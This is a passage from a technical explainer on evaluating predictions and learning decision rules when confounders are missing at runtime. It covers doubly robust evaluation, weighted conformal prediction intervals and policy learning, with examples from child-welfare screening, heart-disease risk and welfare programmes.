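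The gap may have a second cause. Treatment-conditional regression fits its linear formula only to families that staff screened in, while the two-stage methods fit theirs to everyone. Even without confounding, a formula too simple for the data would then fit the screened-in families best. A treatment-conditional model weighted on $V$ would help separate this effect from confounding, but the comparison didn't include one.

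Coston and colleagues also trained a model to predict the screening decisions from the full record, including race and the allegations. When its estimate of whether staff would investigate was used to predict whether an investigation would lead to services, it scored 0.321, worse than all three.

### Heart-disease risk without statins

Boyer tested the evaluation methods on predictions of a person's ten-year risk, without statins, of a heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease. The data came from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, which recruited 6,814 adults in six US communities. Of these, 4,149 met the study's criteria, which included having no earlier statin use or heart disease. There were 288 cardiovascular events and 190 deaths from other causes. Boyer used half of the sample for training and half for testing.

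Both of Boyer's models were logistic regressions on standard predictors such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The ordinary model did not account for whether people started statins during the study. For the weighted model, he stopped following people once they started statins, and gave more weight to those who remained untreated but resembled people who had started. The models for these weights used many more features, including family history, coronary calcium, income-related measures such as employment and insurance, and other medication. The final model left most of these out, so the study has the structure of runtime confounding.

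| Estimate | Squared error, ordinary model | Squared error, weighted model | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, uncorrected | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Error regression | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The uncorrected test favours the ordinary model, and all three corrected estimates favour the weighted one. Both models also have larger squared errors without statins than on recorded outcomes, while their AUCs are higher. (The paper's text describes the corrected AUCs as lower, but its table shows the opposite.)

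The evidence for the weighted model is fairly weak. Its doubly robust error is lower by 0.003, while the standard errors are 0.006 and 0.005. Those standard errors overstate the uncertainty about the difference because both models are evaluated on the same patients, but Boyer doesn't report an interval for the difference.

The three corrected estimates also disagree more than they should. For the ordinary model, they range from 0.086 to 0.109, but they should all converge on the same value if the nuisance models are right. Boyer concludes that at least one nuisance model is probably wrong. Comparing the estimates is a useful check, though agreement wouldn't prove that they were right.

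The models differed more clearly in calibration. The ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins, and the weighted model's estimates were closer. US guidelines recommend statins for eligible people whose untreated risk exceeds 7.5%, so underestimates matter most near that threshold.

### Treatments that continue over time

People can start statins at any point, which makes it harder to say who "received" the decision not to treat. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, extend the evaluation to treatment strategies that last for years and outcomes that can happen at any time. They cite a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under interventions, none of which assessed how well the predictions performed.

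Their method follows each person in the test data only for as long as the person keeps to the strategy. For "never treat", follow-up ends when treatment starts. The people who remain then stand in for similar people who dropped out. At time $t$, each has the weight

$$\prod_{k \le t} \frac{1}{P(A_k = a_k \mid \text{history up to visit } k)},$$

where $A_k$ is the treatment at visit $k$ and $a_k$ is what the strategy prescribes. Someone who had a 90%, then an 80%, then a 50% chance of remaining untreated gets a weight of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. With these weights, Keogh and Van Geloven estimate calibration, ranking and squared error as if everyone had followed the strategy.

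A common shortcut is to test predictions only on people who followed the strategy, without weighting them. In simulations where the model was correct, this shortcut made the "never treat" predictions look miscalibrated and, by squared error, worse than giving everyone the average risk, while the weighted estimates were accurate. When Keogh and Van Geloven broke one of the method's assumptions, the weighted estimates became biased, but they were less biased than the unweighted ones in 58 of 64 comparisons.

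They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant, using 70% of the data to build the models and 30% to test them. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

| | No transplant | Immediate transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.983 | 1.060 |
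| Ranking (c-index, where 0.5 is chance) | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| Reduction in squared error compared with predicting the average | 66.8% | 12.0% |

The model's average predictions were close to the estimated true averages under both strategies. But it was good at identifying who would do badly without a transplant and only slightly better than chance at identifying who would do badly after one. Anyone using it to allocate organs would be relying mostly on its predictions of outcomes without a transplant.

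This kind of evaluation needs test records that include the confounders and the dates when treatment started and stopped, as well as the predictors. A second hospital that records only the runtime features can use the model but can't evaluate it this way. The weights must come from the test data, because doctors in the test data may decide differently from those in the training data.

### Does the evaluation assume what it should test?

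The evaluation can't reveal when training ignorability fails, because it depends on the same assumption. Suppose the county had never recorded the allegations. The evaluator would then estimate a propensity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.18 for every family in the example. The doubly robust estimates would be 0.148 for the biased prediction and 0.162 for the correct one, as in the ordinary test. More data would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study of heart-disease prediction in New Zealand, calls validation an outstanding challenge because counterfactual predictions rest on assumptions that no one can verify.

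Training ignorability fails in child welfare if staff responded to something missing from the records that also predicts the outcome, such as fear in the caller's voice. A referee of Coston and colleagues' paper thought the assumption probably fails because past decisions are likely to reflect systemic bias, but biased decisions don't violate it by themselves. If staff treated families differently because of race, and the records include race, the methods can adjust for it.

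Other failures are easier to detect because the evaluation doesn't depend on the deployed model being right. These include overfitting, a formula that is too simple, and a first-stage model that made too little use of the withheld features. The last is harder to detect if the evaluator uses the same kind of model, which may also underuse those features. Using a different learning method for the evaluation is an easy precaution.

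In their earlier study of the hotline, Coston, Mishler and colleagues compared two models that predicted whether a family would be referred again within six months. One predicted the outcome under whatever decisions staff had made, and the other predicted it if staff screened the call out. Both could use the full record. The first model did better when tested on recorded outcomes, the two did equally well on screened-out calls, and the second did better in the doubly robust evaluation.

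To settle the disagreement, they looked at what social workers did later. If social workers are good judges of risk, the children they later placed outside the home should have had the highest scores, and screened-out children the lowest. The second model's scores followed this pattern, but the first model rated more of the screened-out children as high risk than of any other group. If staff had used each model to screen in half of all calls, the second would have included 73% of the children who were later placed, and the first only a little over 50%. For predicting placement, the first model's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the second's was 0.62.

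This check doesn't use the estimated propensities or error regressions, so it provides additional evidence. But it assumes social workers judge risk well, and they may have relied on some of the same administrative records as the model. It also tests only the ranking of families, so it can't show whether a predicted risk of 0.30 should have been 0.40.

### What a randomised check adds

If an experiment assigns $a$ at random, the withheld features can't influence which cases receive it. The cases that received $a$ are then a representative sample of all the cases in the experiment, so the ordinary held-out test is valid. This test doesn't require the withheld features, a propensity model or any assumption about what past decision-makers knew.

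*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) recommends a randomised trial where an organisation intervenes by a fixed rule. A hospital, for example, may give follow-up calls to every patient whose score on a readmission index exceeds 10. No patient above the cut-off goes without a call, so positivity fails and weighting can't recover what would have happened to them without one. The hospital could suspend the calls for a while, but it would then have to find other work for the team that makes them. In a randomised trial, the team can stay just as busy, and the control group shows what happens without a call.

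Trials are expensive and often small, and the standard test discards the treated group. To make use of that group, Chen and colleagues use the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment, then reweight the treated patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome if untreated. A second version starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and corrects for the estimated treatment effect. They average the two estimates and combine the result with the ordinary control-group estimate. In their experiments, this method picked the better model more often than using the control group alone. However, the gain depends on estimated risks and effects, so the evaluation again relies partly on models. The control-group estimate is still worth reporting separately.

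A randomised check can be fairly small. In the hotline example, randomly screening out about 290 families would give as precise an estimate of the difference between the two predictions as the doubly robust method gives with 1,000 ordinary referrals and perfect nuisance models. The check is more useful for testing the assumptions. If the doubly robust estimate from ordinary records differs clearly from the randomised result for the same kinds of families, either the nuisance models are wrong or the records omit something that mattered.

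Child protection also shows the limits of this approach. An agency could not leave a child in apparent danger to evaluate a model, and Pennsylvania law requires agencies to investigate every abuse referral. An agency could more easily investigate a random sample of families it would otherwise screen out, which would test predictions of what follows an investigation. To test predictions of what follows screening out, it might randomise only the referrals that supervisors consider borderline. The result would apply only to those referrals, and the agency would still depend on the untestable assumption for the most serious ones.

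## Prediction intervals when confounders are missing at runtime

An average can hide differences that matter to a decision. Lei and Candès give the example of a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. Even if the average effect is positive, it is unclear whether a regulator should approve the drug. Similarly, if stroke patients stay in hospital for eight days on average after some treatment, nearly all of them might stay seven to nine days, or most might leave within four days while a few stay for a month.

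A *prediction interval* gives a range for one person's outcome, such as 3 to 13 days, and its *coverage* is the chance that the range contains the outcome. Intervals are mainly useful for numeric outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\nu(v)$ already determines the whole distribution, and a 90% prediction set for a family with a 0.30 risk of harm would contain both "harm" and "no harm".

Whether an interval is enough depends on the aim of the decision. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that someone who wants the best average result needs the probabilities of the possible outcomes, while someone who wants a result they can count on with 90% probability needs only a well-chosen prediction set for the unknown state of the world. They should then take the action with the best worst case in that set.

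### How conformal prediction works

*Conformal prediction* adds intervals to any prediction model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. For each case in the other part, the calibration set, compute a *score* that measures how badly the prediction misses the outcome, such as the absolute error.
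3. Find the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scores, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. For 90% intervals and 99 calibration cases, this is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, keep every outcome whose score would be no larger than that.

If the 90th smallest error is 5 days, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 5 days. The error for a new case from the same population is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is bad, but the intervals will then be wide.

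Another common score measures how far the outcome falls outside the range between estimated low and high quantiles. This lets the interval be wider for people whose outcomes are harder to predict.

The ranking argument fails under runtime confounding because the calibration set has outcomes under decision $a$ only for cases that received $a$. In an invented example, 1,000 stroke patients match on every runtime feature. The withheld feature is blood flow in the brain, which is good in half the patients and poor in the other half. The table shows how often the outcome under treatment $a$ would fall within 4 or 5 days of the prediction.

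| | Good blood flow | Poor blood flow | All patients | Patients who received $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving $a$ | 80% | 20% | 50% | |
| Within 4 days | 93% | 78% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Within 5 days | 98% | 82% | 90% | 94.8% |

A developer who calibrates on the treated patients will choose 4 days and expect 90% coverage. If doctors gave everyone the treatment, the intervals would contain only 85.5% of the outcomes. If doctors had instead preferred to treat patients with poor blood flow, the same mistake would have made the intervals too wide.

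### Why quantiles can't be averaged like means

To use the quantile score, the developer has to estimate quantiles of $Y^a$ given $V$. Averaging over $Z$, as the plug-in method does for $\nu$, doesn't work for quantiles.

Suppose that, among cases with the same $v$, the outcome under $a$ is 0 for the 60% with $Z=0$ and 10 for the 40% with $Z=1$. The median is 0 in the first group and 10 in the second, so the weighted average of the medians is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. But the median across all these cases is 0, because more than half of the outcomes are 0.

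Barnatchez and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting quantiles directly on $V$ with weights. Ordinary quantile regression finds the $\tau$ quantile by minimising the *pinball loss*:

$$\rho_\tau(y-f) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-f) & \text{if } y \ge f,\\ (1-\tau)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y < f.\end{cases}$$

For the median, predictions that are too high or too low by the same amount cost the same. For the 95th percentile, a prediction that is too low costs 19 times as much. Barnatchez and colleagues prove that the quantile function of $Y^a$ given $V$ minimises

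$$E\big[\,w\,\rho_\tau(Y - f(V))\,\big],$$

where $w$ is the combined weight described earlier. (For the $1-\alpha$ quantile, the paper prints the two penalties the wrong way round.)

In the example, suppose past decision-makers chose $a$ for 20% of the cases with $Z=0$ and 80% of those with $Z=1$. Out of 1,000 cases, 440 then received $a$, 120 with an outcome of 0 and 320 with an outcome of 10, so their unweighted median is 10. Weights of 5 and 1.25 make the two groups count as 600 and 400 cases, which changes the median to 0.

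The intervals can still have the right coverage when these quantile estimates are wrong, because the conformal threshold corrects for errors in the score, but better estimates usually make the intervals more useful.

### Two formulas for the threshold

Let $R$ be the score of a case's outcome under $a$. The developer needs the threshold $r$ that a share $1-\alpha$ of the new population would fall below. Probabilities can be averaged over $Z$, so Barnatchez and colleagues work with the probability that a score is below $r$:

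$$q_r(v,z) = P(R \le r \mid V=v, Z=z, A=a, S=1), \qquad m_r(v) = E\big[q_r(V,Z) \mid V=v, S=1\big].$$

As before, $S=1$ marks the training population and $S=0$ the new one. Given the usual causal assumptions and the earlier ones about the two populations, the right threshold solves

$$E\big[m_r(V) \mid S=0\big] = 1-\alpha,$$

which is the plug-in approach, and also

$$\frac{E\big[\,w\,\mathbb{1}\{R \le r\}\,\big]}{P(S=0)} = 1-\alpha,$$

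which is the weighting approach. (Without the division by $P(S=0)$, the constant missing from the paper's formula, the equation may have no solution.)

Both formulas give a threshold of 5 days for the stroke patients, if the new patients resemble the old ones. At that threshold, $q_r$ is 0.98 for good blood flow and 0.82 for poor, so $m_r$ is 0.90. In the weighting formula, 392 of the 400 treated patients with good blood flow are within 5 days, as are 82 of the 100 with poor blood flow. Weights of 1.25 and 5 turn these counts into 490 and 410, which add up to 900 out of 1,000.

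Barnatchez and colleagues' main method combines the two. For each case, in either population, they define

$$\chi(r) = (1-S)\big[m_r - (1-\alpha)\big] + S\,\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\big[q_r - m_r\big] + w\,\big[\mathbb{1}\{R\le r\} - q_r\big],$$

where $\kappa(v) = P(S=1 \mid V=v)$, and they choose the $r$ at which these values add up to zero. The expression starts with the estimated coverage among new cases, minus the target. It then uses all the training cases to correct errors in $m_r$, and the recorded outcomes of those that received $a$ to correct errors in $q_r$. That last correction has the same form as the one in the doubly robust pseudo-outcome. They derive $\chi$ from the *efficient influence curve*, a standard tool for finding the most precise large-sample estimator without assuming a particular form for the data.

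### The algorithm and its coverage guarantee

Solving this equation directly would be slow, because $q_r$ and $m_r$ depend on $r$ and the developer would have to refit them for every candidate threshold. Barnatchez and colleagues instead fit them once, at an initial guess:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set, and split the training set in half.
2. On the whole training set, fit the propensity $\hat\pi$, the population model $\hat\kappa$ and the prediction model that defines the score. On one half, find an initial threshold, for example by weighting.
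3. On the other half, estimate $q_r$ and $m_r$ at the initial threshold.
4. On the calibration set, find the threshold $\hat r$ that makes the sum of $\chi$ zero.
5. For a new case, report every outcome whose score is at most $\hat r$.

They prove that the coverage in the new population is

$$P\big(Y^a \in \hat C(V) \mid S=0\big) = 1-\alpha + O_P\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n} + R_n\right),$$

$$R_n = \sup_r \|\hat q_r - q_r\|\;\|\hat\pi - \pi\| + \sup_r \|\hat m_r - m_r\|\;\|\hat\kappa - \kappa\|.$$

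Here $\hat C(V)$ is the interval, $\|\cdot\|$ is the typical size of an error, and $\sup_r$ takes the worst case over thresholds $r$. As with the doubly robust method for averages, the errors multiply. If each error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring constants, then with 10,000 cases each is about 0.1 and each product is about 0.01. The plug-in approach could miss its target coverage by about 0.1. If the new cases come from the same population as the training cases, $\kappa$ is constant and easy to estimate, so the first product matters most.

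Barnatchez and colleagues also state that $\hat r$ converges to the correct threshold if at least one model in each pair is correct. But the shortcut of fitting $q_r$ and $m_r$ only once requires a good initial threshold. If that threshold comes from weighting and the propensity model is wrong, $\hat q_r$ and $\hat m_r$ may be accurate for the wrong threshold.

If the propensity model gave every stroke patient a 50% chance of treatment, the initial threshold would be 4 days. Suppose the values of $q_r$ and $m_r$ at 4 days are exact and coverage rises linearly between 4 and 5 days. Step 4 would then raise the threshold to about 4.9 days and the coverage to 89.7%, removing most but not all of the error.

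### What the experiments found

Barnatchez and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data adapted from Coston and colleagues. Each case had 15 runtime features, 5 of which mattered, and 15 withheld features, of which 5, 10 or 15 mattered. The withheld features that raised the outcome also made treatment less likely. About 90% of cases belonged to the training population.

They built intervals with 90% target coverage for both potential outcomes, using absolute errors and quantile scores. They compared their main method with simple weighting by $w$ and with a similar debiased method that ignored the withheld features.

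The method that ignored the withheld features had the wrong coverage at every sample size, and the error grew with the number of withheld confounders. The same confounding produced too much coverage with one score and too little with the other, so a developer can't compensate by widening every interval. The main method and simple weighting both reached about 90% coverage at every level of confounding. The main method's intervals were usually no wider than the weighted ones, and its coverage quickly settled around 90% as the sample grew.

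The second test used 1,000 semi-synthetic datasets built from the 2018 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference challenge, which draws on data from a trial of a growth-mindset programme in schools. The researchers withheld two features in the mild version, four in the moderate and six in the severe. Ignoring the withheld features again gave the wrong coverage, especially with quantile scores, and produced the widest intervals.

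Simple weighting did at least as well as the main method here, with good coverage at every sample size, while the main method's coverage was slightly off. Barnatchez and colleagues suspect that $q_r$ and $m_r$, which weighting doesn't need, were hard to estimate in these data. The test also suited weighting because the simulation kept every true propensity between 0.1 and 0.9, so correcting for past decisions never required a weight above 10. Weighting is a reasonable first choice when propensities stay in such a range. The main method is more useful when they don't, or when the propensity model may be wrong.

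### Guarantees for a fixed amount of data

The theorem is asymptotic, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any number of cases. Weighted conformal prediction also does so if the developer knows the true weights, but the version Lei and Candès use needs the new case's weight too, which depends on that case's withheld features.

Feldman and Romano (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information*, addressed this problem before Barnatchez and colleagues did. One of their examples is a tool that predicts what an MRI scan would show. Doctors chose past patients for scans after talking to and examining them, but the tool has to run before a doctor has seen the patient. The method treats each calibration case in turn as the new case and computes the threshold that its weight would give. It then uses a high quantile of these thresholds, such as the 99th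 percentile, for every new case. To allow for the 1% of thresholds above that percentile, each threshold aims for 91% coverage when the overall target is 90%.

Feldman and Romano prove that this gives at least the target coverage with any amount of data if the true propensities are known. They tested it on data about 747 children, predicting what their later cognitive test scores would be without specialist home visits. Their method reached the target of 90% coverage, while methods that ignored the withheld feature fell short. Its intervals were about as wide as those from a method that used the feature. The test relied on the true propensities, which no one knows when the data come from ordinary human decisions.

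*Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) adds a method that fills in missing outcomes instead of reweighting the recorded ones. The filled-in values have to vary the way real outcomes do. Filling in averages would make the outcomes look too predictable and the intervals too narrow.

For outcomes and confounders with only a few possible values, Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, give a guarantee that doesn't require known propensities. They estimate the probability of each outcome under the decision from simple counts, adding 1 to every count. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, the estimated risk of harm if staff screened out everyone would be

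$$\frac{501}{1001}\times\frac{41}{401} + \frac{501}{1001}\times\frac{51}{101} \approx 0.304,$$

slightly above the true 0.30. If the estimate for some outcome, such as a patient's death, is at most 1 in 100, the developer can rule that outcome out with at most a 1% chance of error. The added counts matter more when $Z$ has many possible values, so the method wouldn't suit hundreds of administrative features. Vovk and Wang leave numeric outcomes for later work.

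### Average coverage and coverage for each person

These guarantees all concern *average* coverage across the new population. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's intervals could contain the true outcome for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, as long as they did so more often for older patients.

Patients would presumably prefer a 95% chance that their own interval contains their outcome. Barber and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of a continuous feature unless its intervals have infinite average length. A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Using 99.5% intervals for everyone achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that this kind of solution is essentially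 the best possible.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility results for conditional means and medians similar to those for intervals, so a developer also can't get an assumption-free guarantee for an estimate of $\nu(v)$ at each $v$.

Developers can improve on the average guarantee. Good quantile estimates make the intervals adapt to each person's runtime features, and Barber and colleagues give a method that ensures coverage in a limited collection of groups chosen in advance. But even if coverage is exact for each $v$, it can differ among people with the same $v$ but different values of the missing confounders. The stroke patients all have the same $v$, so their intervals have the same width. At 5 days, coverage is exactly 90% for the whole group, but 98% for patients with good blood flow and 82% for those with poor blood flow. To reach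 90% for both, the hospital would have to give everyone an interval wide enough for the patients with poor blood flow.

### Comparing intervals for different decisions

Prediction intervals with the right coverage for each action separately can still mislead someone who uses them to choose an action. Zheng and Jin (2026) point out in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* that such intervals aren't guaranteed to cover the outcome of the chosen action at the intended rate.

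Suppose a hospital has 90% prediction intervals for patients' outcomes under two treatments. The interval for treatment A is too optimistic for 10% of patients, and the interval for treatment B is too optimistic for a different 10%. If doctors always choose the treatment whose interval looks better, they may choose the one with the over-optimistic interval for all of these patients. Then 20% of patients will have an outcome outside the interval for the treatment they received.

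A simple remedy is to use 95% intervals for both treatments. At most 10% of patients then have an error in either interval, so the interval for the chosen treatment is correct at least 90% of the time. Zheng and Jin propose a less conservative procedure that directly targets coverage under the chosen treatment. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, it led to better results than existing methods while maintaining the guaranteed coverage.

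Barnatchez and colleagues describe how two 95% intervals, one for the outcome with treatment and one for the outcome without it, also give a 90% interval for the treatment's effect on one person. If the intervals for a patient's stay are 3 to 9 days with treatment and 5 to 14 days without it, the interval for the effect runs from 11 fewer days to 4 more. Such intervals tend to be very wide because they allow for the best outcome under one decision coinciding with the worst under the other.

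## Choosing actions, and what the missing information is worth

Biased predictions can lead someone to the wrong decision, a loss that better training removes. But even correct predictions from the runtime features can lead to a worse choice than the full record would, and only collecting the missing information removes that loss.

In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 referrals involve serious allegations. If staff screen the family out, the risk of harm is 0.10 in mild cases and 0.50 in serious ones. Investigating lowers these risks to 0.08 and 0.20. Suppose the agency also counts the staff time and the distress to the family in each investigation as equivalent to a 0.10 risk of harm.

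| Rule | Mild cases | Serious cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the biased predictions | Screen out | Screen out | 0.30 |
| Best rule that uses only $V$ | Investigate | Investigate | 0.24 |
| Best rule that uses $V$ and $Z$ | Screen out | Investigate | 0.20 |

Treatment-conditional regression estimates an expected loss of 0.18 for screening out and 0.176 + 0.10 = 0.276 for investigating, so the agency screens everyone out. The correct values are 0.30 and 0.24, so investigating everyone is better. An agency that could also use the call would investigate only the serious cases, for an average loss of (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. Better training therefore reduces the loss by 0.06 per case, and having the call would reduce it by another 0.04.

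Both losses depend on the cost of investigating. At a cost of 0.20, screening everyone out is the best rule based on $V$, so the biased predictions lead to the right choice and cause no loss. The call would then be worth 0.05 per case. If investigations cost nothing, the agency would investigate everyone with or without the call, so the call would be worth nothing.

The staff in the example did better than the best rule based on $V$. Their decisions led to 178 cases of harm and 500 investigations, an average cost of 0.228. They were less consistent than a rule, investigating some mild cases and screening out some serious ones, but what they learned from hearing the calls more than made up for this.

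### Learning a rule for a single decision

If a rule can take any form, the developer needs only $\nu(v)$ for each decision and can choose the decision with the lower total cost at each $v$. But agencies often want something simpler, such as a points score with a cut-off. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, recommend searching for the best such rule directly. Let $d(V)$ be the decision that a rule makes, and let $Y$ be the benefit after subtracting any costs. The average benefit of using the rule is

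$$W(d) = E\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{A=d(V)\}}{P(A \mid V,Z)}\,Y\right],$$

where the denominator is the probability of the decision that the person actually received. The developer estimates $W(d)$ for every rule of the permitted form and picks the highest. The rule uses only $V$, while the weights use the full record.

Kitagawa and Tetenov call the best rule of any form *first-best* and the best permitted rule *second-best*. They prove that when the propensities are known and bounded away from 0 and 1, on average the learned rule falls short of the second-best by at most a constant times $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ measures how complicated the permitted rules are. For a linear score with a cut-off, $k$ is one more than the number of features in the score, so withheld features don't add to it. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate than $1/\sqrt n$ without further assumptions.

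Their example is a US job-training experiment with 11,204 adults, two-thirds of whom were randomly offered the programme. The rules use education and past earnings but leave out race, gender and age, which policymakers usually can't use. Net of the programme's cost of \$774 per person, offering it to everyone gained an estimated \$385 per person over 30 months. Offering it only to people with a positive predicted effect in a linear regression gained \$466, and the best linear rule gained \$712. The two linear rules gave past earnings opposite signs. A regression that is too simple for the data can fit outcomes well on average and still misplace the boundary between decisions. But the evidence for the \$712 gain is weak, because its 95% interval runs from −\$107 to \$1,532.

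Random assignment meant that leaving out race, gender and age could not bias that analysis. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) gives an example where leaving out a feature could cause bias. California's GAIN programme offered welfare recipients education and help with finding work. Four counties ran randomised trials, but each assigned a different share of people to the programme, between 50% and 86%, and average incomes without the programme also differed between counties. Pooling the 19,170 people without recording their county therefore creates confounding. In the pooled data, 81% of white registrants and 76% of others were assigned to the programme, and white registrants also earned more without it.

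Athey and Wager use race and gender to estimate the outcome and propensity models, then leave them out of the rule. Let $\hat\Gamma_i$ be the doubly robust pseudo-outcome for the programme's effect on person $i$, less the programme's cost. Their rule maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(2d(V_i)-1\big)\,\hat\Gamma_i,$$

which adds $\hat\Gamma_i$ for people whom the rule treats and subtracts it for everyone else. Any software for weighted classification can look for such a rule, with the sign of $\hat\Gamma_i$ as the label and its size as the weight. They prove that this keeps the $1/\sqrt n$ rate even when the developer has to estimate the propensities, as long as the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough. The guarantee that Kitagawa and Tetenov give for estimated propensities is generally slower.

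Athey and Wager could check the adjustment because the separate trials gave them each county's true assignment probabilities. A raw comparison of the pooled data put the programme's effect at \$208 of income per quarter. Adjusting for the recorded features lowered the estimate to \$141, close to the \$146 they got using the true probabilities. The adjustment used all 28 features, so this doesn't show how much bias dropping only race and gender would cause.

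Their preferred rule was a decision tree with two levels of questions. It beat random assignment by \$98 per quarter by their estimate, and by \$81 when calculated with the true probabilities. For the same kind of tree trained by weighting alone, the corresponding gains were \$73 and \$55. The standard errors were \$26 to \$28, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from these figures.

### When decisions repeat

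A doctor may adjust a patient's treatment at every visit, and each choice can affect the patient's later condition and later choices. Kim and colleagues extend runtime confounding to this setting. At visit $t$, the records contain $V_t$, $Z_t$, the decision $A_t$ and a reward $R_t$, such as a measure of health. Let $H_t$ be the full history up to the decision, and let $H_t^V$ be the same history without the withheld features, but still including past decisions and rewards.

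A rule $d$ gives the probability $d_t(a \mid H_t^V)$ of choosing $a$ at visit $t$. The aim is to maximise its value $J(d)$, the expected total reward, with later rewards possibly discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Kim and colleagues assume that training ignorability holds at every visit, given the full history, and that every decision always had a probability of at least $\eta$.

To estimate a rule's value from old records, they weight each patient's reward at visit $t$ by

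$$\rho_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{d_s(A_s \mid H_s^V)}{P(A_s \mid H_s)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the rule, which can use only runtime features, would have made the recorded decision. The denominator is the probability that the original decision-maker would have made it, given the full history. For the rule "investigate everyone" in the example, weights of 5 for investigated mild cases and 1.25 for investigated serious ones give the correct rate of harm, 0.14. If a developer dropped $Z$, the denominator would be $P(A_s \mid H_s^V)$, every investigated case would get a weight of 2, and the estimate would again be 0.176.

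#### How the bias grows

Repeated reviews can make this error worse. Suppose staff review each family once a month, the seriousness of the allegation never changes, and staff learn of any harm only after the last review. Families who are never investigated have a risk of 0.10 or 0.50, as before, so the true average under "never investigate" is 0.30 however many reviews there are.

| Reviews | Mild cases screened out every time | Serious cases screened out every time | Estimate without $Z$ |
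|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 320 | 20 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 256 | 4 | 0.106 |

Each review removes most of the remaining serious cases, so the families left differ more and more from the whole group. After three reviews, the estimate is close to the risk for mild cases alone.

Past outcomes can also introduce errors into a rule. Suppose harm comes to light between reviews, and the rule can use this information. In the old records, 50 of the 90 screened-out families that came to harm (56%) had serious allegations. If a rule screened everyone out at the first review, the figure would be 250 out of 300 (83%). A rule trained without $Z$ would therefore underestimate how much early harm reveals about the family.

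#### The doubly robust estimate of a rule's value

Kim and colleagues combine the weights with predictions of future rewards. Let $q_t(H_t,a)$ be the expected reward from visit $t$ onwards if the patient receives $a$ now and the rule makes all later decisions. Averaging over the rule's choice at visit $t$ gives

$$\bar q_t(H_t) = \sum_a d_t(a \mid H_t^V)\,q_t(H_t,a).$$

The developer fits these functions backwards, starting with the last visit, where only one reward remains. At each earlier visit, the outcome to predict is the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the next visit's $\bar q$. The estimated value of the rule is the average over patients of

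$$\bar q_1(H_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_t\,\big[R_t + \gamma\,\bar q_{t+1}(H_{t+1}) - q_t(H_t,A_t)\big],$$

with $\bar q_{T+1}=0$. With one visit and a rule that always chooses $a$, this is the pseudo-outcome from the doubly robust method. With more visits, each bracket corrects the prediction made at one of them. The $q$ functions use the withheld features even though the rule can't.

With cross-fitting, the errors in the estimated propensities and in $q$ multiply as before. If the products shrink fast enough, the estimate for a fixed rule has an ordinary confidence interval, and no regular estimator is more precise in large samples. The developer learns a rule by searching for the one with the highest estimated value.

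### The runtime gap and how to test for it

Kim and colleagues prove that the learned rule $\hat d$ falls short of the best rule with full information, $d^*$, by at most

$$J(d^*) - J(\hat d) \;\le\; \Delta + O_P\!\left(\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The *runtime gap* $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the best rule that uses the full history and the best rule that uses the runtime history. In the example with one decision, the gap is 0.04. The second term comes from learning with limited data and shrinks as the number of records grows.

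Since the records contain the withheld features, the developer can estimate the gap before paying to collect anything. Kim and colleagues split the patients into two parts. They use the first part to learn one rule from the full history and another from the runtime history, and the second to estimate the difference in value between the two rules. In the example, with exact nuisance functions and 1,000 referrals in the second part, the 95% interval for the gap would typically run from about 0.01 to 0.07.

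That interval is for the difference between the two *learned* rules. To treat it as an interval for the true gap, Kim and colleagues assume that each learned rule's shortfall from the best rule of its kind shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Their bound guarantees only a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, which Kitagawa and Tetenov showed no method can beat in general. Faster rates are possible if the permitted rules include the best possible rule and few people are close to the point where both decisions are equally good. Without such conditions, it's safer to read the interval as a comparison of two particular rules.

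The test is also least reliable when there is no gap, because the two learned rules may then be identical, leaving no variation from which to calculate a p-value. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a minimum amount of variation.

### Choosing which features to collect

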